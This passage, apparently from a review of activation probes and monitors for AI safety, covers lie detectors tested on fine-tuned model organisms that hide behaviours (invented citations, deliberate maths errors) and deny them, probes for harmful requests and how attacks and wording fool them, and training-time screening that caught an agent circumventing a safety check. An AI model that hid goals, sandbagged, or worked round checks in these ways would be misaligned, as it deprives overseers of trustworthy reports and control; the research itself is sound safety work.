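For prompted lies, they selected quiz questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, every detector tended to do better on more capable models. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 on several of the strongest models but only 0.53 on Llama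 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

To study trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the transcripts with the prompt removed. One type of organism invents citations when asked about AI safety. Another makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics, but only in English. All the organisms deny their hidden behaviour when asked.

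Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the chain of thought and discarded transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected behaviour outside the training data. In one example, a user asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", which depends on the writer's gender. The organism trained to assume that the user was female chose the feminine form, but when asked directly, it answered that it did not know the user's gender. In such tests, the gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

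The table gives median results on prompted and trained lies for the same two Qwen models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because it read the same kind of text that the researchers used to decide which examples counted as lies. A model with the same hidden beliefs but less revealing reasoning would have been excluded from the test, and the judge would probably have done worse on it.

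The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies but very different balanced accuracies. Cooney and colleagues set every threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, but scores from conversations about hidden behaviour may fall in a different range. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68. The "did you lie?" probe comes close to that limit, while the two-instruction probe stays near chance because its threshold is in the wrong place.

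The researchers tested whether fine-tuning was the cause by putting the gender secret in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen model. The two-instruction probe was still at chance, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems unsuited to this behaviour however the model acquires it. The "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 with the prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning weakens the signal this probe detects.

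Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an investigation. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The researchers conclude that the weak hope remains plausible but that current methods are far from fulfilling the strong one. They recommend trying more varied training data and probes that read several layers.

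### More data and larger probes

In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published an attempt at both. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half with a knowing falsehood and half without. About three-quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, a user asks whether the last answer was accurate, and the reply is "Yes" or "No". The first answer and the reply can each be honest or false, which gives four combinations. A probe that detects only whether something earlier in the conversation was untrue can't do well on all four.

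The researchers compared four kinds of probe that each read six layers. The simplest averages the results of a linear probe at each layer. The axial probe, which makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents a concept, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model they used in their work on hidden goals, the simplest probe has about 31,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million.

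They often insert a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the text under examination and write the model's reply themselves. They run the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", then compute

contrast = score with the lying reply − score with the truthful reply.

The replies are labelled lying or truthful on the assumption that the model lied. Suppose a liar's conversation scores 3 with "Yes" and 1 with "No", and an honest conversation on a sensitive subject scores 3.2 and 3.9. On the "Yes" reply alone, the honest conversation looks slightly worse. The contrast, "Yes" minus "No", is 2 for the liar and −0.7 for the honest model. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as a sensitive subject.

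They tested introspective falsehoods in three ways. In the first, a model chose the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten and then saw a hint that favoured a different answer. The probes had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The axial probe was close to perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. The changed answer is a doubtful example of a lie, because the model might take the hint as real evidence and sincerely change its mind. The inserted reply, which claims that the model would have given the same answer without the hint, is a better example.

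The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. It included only answers that another model had graded as almost entirely truthful or almost entirely deceptive, which makes the task easier. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A probe could also score well by recognising the style of an official statement, whether or not the model believed it.

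The third test used hidden goals, and seven of its eight model organisms came from Cooney and colleagues. In the most striking comparison, two organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The denials looked the same once the reasoning was removed, yet the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

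Because these activations came from two differently trained models, some of the separation could reflect other differences between them. The researchers also compared each organism's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms and 0.63 for the one that underperforms in mathematics.

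Probes trained on FIBS also detected agents carrying out secret side tasks, with best AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

### Why the two studies disagree

The widest apparent gap between the results, 0.65 against 0.995, compares two different measures, balanced accuracy and AUROC. The AUROC figure also comes from a single favourable pairing. The table compares the better of AISI's two probes with the axial probe.

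| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | True and false answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 transcripts of many kinds |
| Layers read | One | Six |
| Follow-up question | The model answers it | The researchers insert both possible answers |
| Score | One reading | Difference between two readings |
| Median AUROC on trained lies | 0.75 | 0.91 |

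Measured the same way, the gap is 0.16, which is still large. FAR.AI's own baseline casts doubt on the obvious explanation, which is that FAR.AI used much better training data and larger probes. For this baseline, FAR.AI used the model's probabilities for the two replies to the follow-up question to compute how strongly the model favoured the reply admitting a falsehood. This self-report score uses no probe or training data, and its median AUROC on the same eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908.

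So neither FIBS nor a large probe was necessary for a typical result above 0.9 on these organisms. Much of the improvement probably comes from how the researchers posed the question. An organism trained to deny its secret will usually reply that it told the truth, but the probability it gives to the other reply can still reveal a difference. The exact wording seems to matter less. When Cooney and colleagues asked whether the model had been honest or truthful instead of whether it had lied, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

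The choice of examples may also have helped. Cooney and colleagues removed transcripts whose reasoning showed no sign of the hidden belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed doubtful cases from both groups by keeping only false denials that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not. Their honest examples were denials of other hidden goals, while Cooney and colleagues' control questions for the gender organisms were about things like the user's age or hair colour.

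The extra data and capacity seem to matter more on agents, where the best probes beat self-report and performance was still rising when the researchers reached the end of their training set. Most of the four probe designs scored similarly on the largest models, although on Kimi K3 the axial probe reached 0.98 and the simple linear one 0.89. More varied prompts had not helped in AISI's single experiment with them, where the two-instruction probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. That training set was far narrower than FIBS, so the result is weak evidence about data on FIBS's scale.

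The studies agree more closely on the gender organisms. FAR.AI's probes scored 0.81 and 0.83 on them, while AISI's simpler probe scored 0.90 to 0.93 on a closely related model that was given the same secret in a prompt. Fine-tuning seems to make at least some lies harder to detect, even for FAR.AI's stronger method.

FIBS has two limitations that could affect both sides of the comparison. Only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning, and most of its situations are simple and artificial. FAR.AI took up the second limitation in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of realistic agent tasks in several domains. The team uses it to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as models get larger. The dataset is fully synthetic, and more realistic tasks don't by themselves show what a model believes about a goal it acquired in training.

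### When a probe finds nothing

The organism that underperforms in mathematics shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working properly and that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when simply asked about it. In support, they found that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. This fits AISI's finding that the organism nearly always reasoned about underperforming when given a mathematics problem.

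Another possible explanation is that the researchers may have removed the signal when they removed the model's reasoning before running the probe. The false denials in this test had all passed a filter based on that reasoning, so the model had apparently referred to the hidden behaviour just before denying it. Adding an example of the behaviour also makes the task easier, because the transcript then contains evidence against the denial. A researcher can excuse any missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, so that claim needs evidence from something other than the probe.

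The system prompt of FAR.AI's eighth model organism marks the user as a business customer or a free user. With business customers, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. With free users, it was trained to behave much like the original model. The probe separated its false denials to business customers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked about the same goal, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

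The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If they are right, the probe is correct about belief but useless to an auditor who happens to ask as a free user. The cost is easy to calculate. When a probe with recall R and false-positive rate F stays silent, the odds that the model has the goal are multiplied by

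(1 − R)/(1 − F).

With business customers, R was 94% and F was 2%, so the factor is about 0.06. An auditor who started at 50% suspicion would end at a little under 6%. That is about 94% confidence, just short of the 95% in Cooney and colleagues' example of the strong hope. With free users, R and F were both 2%, so the factor is 1 and the auditor's suspicion should stay at 50%, even though the model and its hidden goal are the same in both cases.

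## Whether a user's request is harmful or high in stakes

Request monitors read what a user has asked, usually before the model answers, and estimate whether an answer could do harm. Companies have taken them further than any other kind of concept monitor. Google has put probes for cyberattack requests into Gemini, and Anthropic has run a probe for dangerous-weapons requests on a month of Claude's traffic. The savings in computation are large and well established. It is less clear what the probes detect, because "harmful request" mixes four properties that usually occur together in training data:

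- the topic, such as hacking or toxic chemicals
- the harm that could follow from an answer
- the user's purpose
- the model's own inclination to refuse.

They come apart in cases like these.

| Request | Sensitive topic? | Could an answer do serious harm? | Does the user mean harm? | Is a model likely to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security teacher asks how a famous data breach worked | Yes | Hardly | No | Probably not |
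| An attacker asks the same question in the same words | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Probably not |
| An attacker asks for help breaking into a named company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A parent asks how much of a medicine is safe for a baby | No | Yes, if it is wrong | No | No |
| A programmer asks how to kill a Python process | No | No | No | Possibly |

If a training set contrasts requests like the one about the named company with everyday questions, a probe can score perfectly by learning any of the four columns.

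No probe can distinguish a teacher from an attacker who copies the teacher's question. Activations depend only on the text, so identical conversations get identical scores. If one in 1,000 people who send that message is an attacker, even the best possible probe can only give a 0.1% chance that the sender is one, and an operator who blocks the message blocks 999 other people for every attacker. A probe can use differences between conversations, such as a teacher's description of a classroom exercise, but this evidence of the user's purpose may be false.

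### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a probe trained to detect harm can easily end up detecting refusal instead. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by collecting harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for each of these requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had accepted.

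At the last token of the user's message, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after the message, they resembled those for harmless requests. By then the activations reflected what the model was about to do. A monitor that reads this last formatting token could therefore miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones that matter most.

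Subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones, both taken at the end of the user's message, gives a direction for harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 this direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusal. Adding either direction to the model's activations makes it refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No", and it still did when they added the refusal direction, but adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly".

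The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. A reader of the researchers' post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a true refusal would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction brings out words that express refusal, and that which words appear depends on the context. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The change from "No" to "Certainly" for the cake request is better evidence, because a push towards refusing could not have produced it.

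Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. On one set of disguised harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's own refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The signal also persisted after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that attacks can suppress both directions.

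The harmfulness direction varied across risk categories more than the refusal direction did. This is a reason to train a separate probe for each category, and the monitors Google and Anthropic built each focus on one field.

### High-stakes conversations

The probe built by McKenzie and colleagues is meant to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, regardless of the user's purpose. Both a patient's question about symptoms and a request for help with harassment qualify, so the right response to an alarm may be a more careful answer rather than suspicion of the user.

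The researchers used GPT-4o to generate high- and low-stakes situations, then messages for each in various tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7 for stakes or below 8 for confidence. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

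They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these synthetic messages, then tested them on 6,461 examples from six existing datasets. Most of these came from real people and included medical notes and messages about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, which is good evidence that the probes had learned more than patterns specific to the synthetic dataset.

The test was still easier than live traffic because the researchers dropped ambiguous cases from it as well. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by matching how GPT-4o labels high-stakes requests. People who labelled a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes more than with each other's.

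The probes did about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters had higher AUROCs than the probes, as did a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama. The probes needed about a million times less computation. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the results, and with more examples, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

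A language model can still help with the uncertain cases. When the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama classified only the 40% of conversations where the probe's output was least certain, the combination performed as well as using Llama for all of them. Combining the probe with the prompted 70-billion-parameter model saved computation but didn't improve on that model's best result.

Single words and short phrases still caused errors. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes made the probe less reliable on high-stakes conversations.

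### Harm or wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests for each probe. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful requests from two other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets, so a probe could do well on them without representing harm.

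To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous part of each harmful request but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased them to avoid the original pattern, the probes classified 83 to 100% correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of a separate set of safe questions that contained alarming words, including one about killing a Python process.

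These results are convincing evidence that the study's probes had learned wording. Wang and colleagues go further and treat the problem as inherent in probing, because a logistic regression and a small neural network failed in the same way. But all these classifiers learned from data in which every harmful request came from one source and every harmless request from another. After Smith and colleagues corrected accidental differences between harmful and harmless requests, their linear probe did very well on requests from unfamiliar sources.

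Two experimental details may also make the probes look worse than they are. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a shift in scores between datasets could explain part of the collapse in accuracy even if the probes still ranked the requests reasonably well. GPT-4o's instructions were to substitute harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, so some edited requests may have resembled misspelt harmful ones.

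When the researchers asked three of the models whether requests were safe, accuracy was at least 96.5%. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, the test included only the original requests, whose wording also reveals the answer, so it doesn't show how the models would have judged the request about bread.

The obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests that share the vocabulary and form of harmful ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both done this, and it helped but did not fully solve the problem.

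### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Cybersecurity is a hard test because attackers and defenders discuss the same tools and weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes partly on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Security experts selected and labelled these requests, which include questions about how a past breach worked, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from learners on training sites. The table gives the results for new requests of this kind alongside other tests. The Gemini models in the table are general language models instructed to detect attacks.

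| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
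| Weighted rolling mean probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe with a plain mean | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The better probes respond to more than the topic, since they flagged only 5 to 7% of the harmless security requests and caught about 90% of short attacks. But the rolling mean probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security requests, almost ten times its false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, so it would wrongly flag security professionals and students far more often than other users.

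The weighted error partly hides this difference because it gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security request 2. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are very rare and because they consider occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable. A company that sells to security teams might choose different weights, and could then prefer another detector.

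The paper describes one of its probes as better than all the language models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error in the paper's table. It is fairer to say that the best probes come close to Flash and clearly beat Flash Lite. None of the detectors, including the language models, was close to reliable on disguised attacks.

The attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, because nearly all of its attention went to the ordinary tokens in long prompts. According to the paper, this kind of weighting causes false alarms on long prompts, but in the main results this probe flagged none of the harmless ones.

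Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much. A single long prompt can produce a million activations, so the full training set doesn't fit in the chips' memory, and the software has to keep moving data in and out. The weighted rolling mean, which compares only ten tokens at a time, performs nearly as well when trained on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising programs, to search for better probe designs. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 variants, and closed about half the gap between that probe and the best achievable error. Some of the apparent progress was luck, because a probe's score also depends on its random starting weights. The researchers trained each of their probes from 100 starting points and kept the one that did best on validation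 data. This typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the plain linear probe to the best design reduced it by about 4.

### The cost of the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues' cascade sends Gemini Flash only the requests that the probe classifies with low confidence. Its error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash. Sending more increased the error, presumably because Flash then overrode some of the probe's correct classifications. A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone still had a lower error.

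Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while using it less than 10% of the time. The chart they cite shows weighted error, which also includes false alarms. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curves from the test data. The cost saving is therefore much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

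Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful, but their error rates come from test sets instead of live traffic. The study covers only user inputs, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect harm that first appears in the model's answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system checks the model's answer as well as the user's message. In the version that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, a separate classifier read each one. The classifiers learn from synthetic examples written to follow a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed, which here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the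 cost of running the model.

Some answers look harmless without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* introduced a classifier that reads both and keeps checking while the model writes. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. The table compares the four systems. Its last column comes from people Anthropic paid to look for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

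| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

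z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4. The combined score is −0.7, so with a threshold of 0 the system answers. If the classifier had given it −1, the combined score would be 0.65 and the system would refuse. The classifier can overrule the probe only when its own score is fairly far from 0.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores requests without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the combined system would have refused 0.05%. The researchers don't say how many of these refusals would have been mistaken, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have wrongly refused.

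The probe's main contribution is reducing computation. The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single classifier for the whole exchange, and about eight times less than the cascade without a probe. Both of those systems refused fewer queries, though. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which exaggerates the improvement, because the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

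The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, and no attack worked on all eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate.

### Training a probe to wait for the harmful part

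A probe that checks an answer as it is generated is harder to train than one that checks finished text, because the labels describe whole exchanges and most of a harmful exchange may be harmless. For example, two chemistry conversations can begin with the same words before one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is dangerous.

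*Constitutional Classifiers++* solves this by giving more weight to places where the probe's score is high. With z̄ₜ as the average score over the last 16 tokens, y as the label and ℓ as the log loss, it minimises

L = Σₜ wₜ ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Suppose three successive averages are −4, −4 and 3, and τ is 1. The third gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on its opening add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the high third score is wrong and produces a loss of about 3. This penalty makes sense because one high score is enough to stop an answer when the probe is in use.

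The same weighting can encourage a probe to look for a few telling words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Two of them had also worked on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though the project had trained on plenty of harmless scientific text. He, Sel and colleagues conclude that the training objective is part of the cause, so more data of the same kind won't be enough.

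Their alternative averages the K highest window scores, with K set to 8, and uses this average z for the whole exchange. The loss is

L = ℓ(y, σ(z)) + λ(1 − y)V,

where V measures how unevenly the suspicious passages score. The factor 1 − y applies this penalty only to harmless exchanges. In a harmful exchange, the evidence may really be in several separate places, and the researchers found that penalising unevenness there could make detection worse.

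The reported improvement in recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 35.55% over strong earlier probes that also work during generation. The method also removed 31% of the error remaining at an AUROC of 97.4%, which implies a new AUROC of about 98.2%. The gain was smaller on chemistry requests. There, the earlier method scored 78.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and the new one 81.7%, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates, and scores varied by one to three points between runs. Reading the output of the small network in each layer instead of the residual stream changed chemistry scores more, by up to 12 points.

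One sufficiently strong word could raise the scores of all eight required windows, because the windows move along one token at a time and each token falls within 16 of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance still declines in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where harmless discussion can produce the same sustained pattern as a harmful plan.

### False alarms on legitimate users

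A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for particular users. If a system wrongly refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, and all of these mistakes affect biologists, who account for 1% of the traffic, then it wrongly refuses 5% of biologists' exchanges. The published averages don't show how evenly the mistakes are spread, but the results on security questions and harmless science both suggest that experts are wrongly refused more often than other users.

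Anthropic accepted many more interventions when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the January study, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers cover a much wider range of requests. A weaker answer is also better for the user than a refusal, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify.

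The launch announcement describes the classifiers as separate AI systems and doesn't mention a probe, so it's unclear from the announcement whether a probe screens cyber requests first, as one did for weapons requests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In effect, the company chose to classify partly by topic. It did so openly for biology and chemistry, sending most requests in those fields to the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

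Anthropic has since adjusted this boundary but kept it in place. It suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company trained a new classifier to close a reported gap, although the behaviour involved only routine defensive security work. When the model returned on 1 July, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* warned that the classifier might cause false positives. Claude Fable 5.1 keeps additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 1 September.

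Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, to selected defenders and infrastructure providers, and it planned similar access for some biology researchers. Because this approach considers who is asking, it can separate a security teacher from an attacker even when their messages are identical. Users without this access still depend on what the classifiers can infer from the text.

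## What the model itself intends when it acts

A model can carry out a harmless request in a harmful way. For example, a developer may ask an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a browser) to repair a program, and the agent may delete the test that revealed the fault. Monitors for such misconduct examine the agent's activations for signs of what it is about to do, or of how it represents what it is doing. These monitors have helped researchers find episodes worth investigating, but they have been much less reliable at predicting what an agent will do next. There is only limited evidence that they add anything to a careful reading of the transcript.

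"Intent" can mean several things here. Suppose the agent's instructions forbid any change to the tests, and it deletes one anyway. Its activations might contain:

- a plan, if they represent the deletion some steps ahead as a way to finish the task
- a prediction, if a probe can forecast from them that a deletion comes next
- a recognition, if they represent the deletion as breaking a rule.

An agent may recognise that a step is forbidden and refuse to take it for that reason. It may also take a forbidden step, such as deleting a file, with no sign that it has registered the rule. A probe can predict an action simply because the situation makes that action likely, as when the agent has only one tool. Bad intent usually means that the agent both plans an action and recognises that it is forbidden, but a typical monitor detects only one of the plan, the recognition or the likelihood of the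 action.

The timing of signs of deception in a model's activations can help show whether the model planned to deceive or only noticed a discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the mismatch. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, produced references to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of SAE features supported this conclusion by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mainly on that earlier result.

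### Screening transcripts from training

Anthropic monitored internal features on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to the model's April 2026 system card, the researchers began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, distress and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. An automated system wrote contrastive pairs for each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. The researchers added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

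At intervals they sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. They flagged a transcript for a feature if

maxₜ fₜ > q,

where fₜ is the feature's strength at token t and q is the 99th percentile of the same maximum over a calibration set. A system built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and read the most worrying clusters themselves.

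The pipeline relies heavily on its later steps. By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whether or not anything is wrong with them. With 50 independent features, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or nearly 40%, of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. A percentile threshold also catches only unusually high scores. If 3% of the calibration transcripts contained reward hacking and had the highest scores, the threshold would fall among them, and about two-thirds of equally bad transcripts would go unflagged.

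In one flagged transcript, the model searched its files for the criteria for grading its work, and a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered doing this. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, so nobody would have spotted a problem by checking only the result. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as binding.

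This monitoring ran on training transcripts, not live use, so it didn't block any answers to users. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems the pipeline found, but it never used the features as a direct training signal. Repairing a faulty task changes what the model learns without rewarding it for keeping a feature inactive. The published episodes show that the pipeline can find real problems, but they are only a few examples out of many. Anthropic doesn't report what share of problems the pipeline missed or how often it raised false alarms.

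### Breaking a rule without treating it as wrong

A model may represent an action as getting round a check without representing it as wrong. During Anthropic's internal use of an early version of the model, an automated safety check stopped the model from adding a risky setting to a script. The model acknowledged that the check was right, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to switch it on. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active while it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned none of these.

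Anthropic concluded that these features tracked that the model was circumventing a check, and did not show that it considered this wrong. On their own, the features look like evidence that the model knew it was doing something wrong, but the NLA's descriptions of the same episode presented the workaround as legitimate and the decision as properly left to the user. The check caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a script without it.

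The descriptions are uncertain evidence because NLAs often invent details. Even so, an alarm from the "policy violation" feature does not establish that the agent knowingly exceeded its permission, since it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The alarm is a good reason to examine the action, but developers also need to find out which explanation is right, because the answer affects how they should retrain the model.

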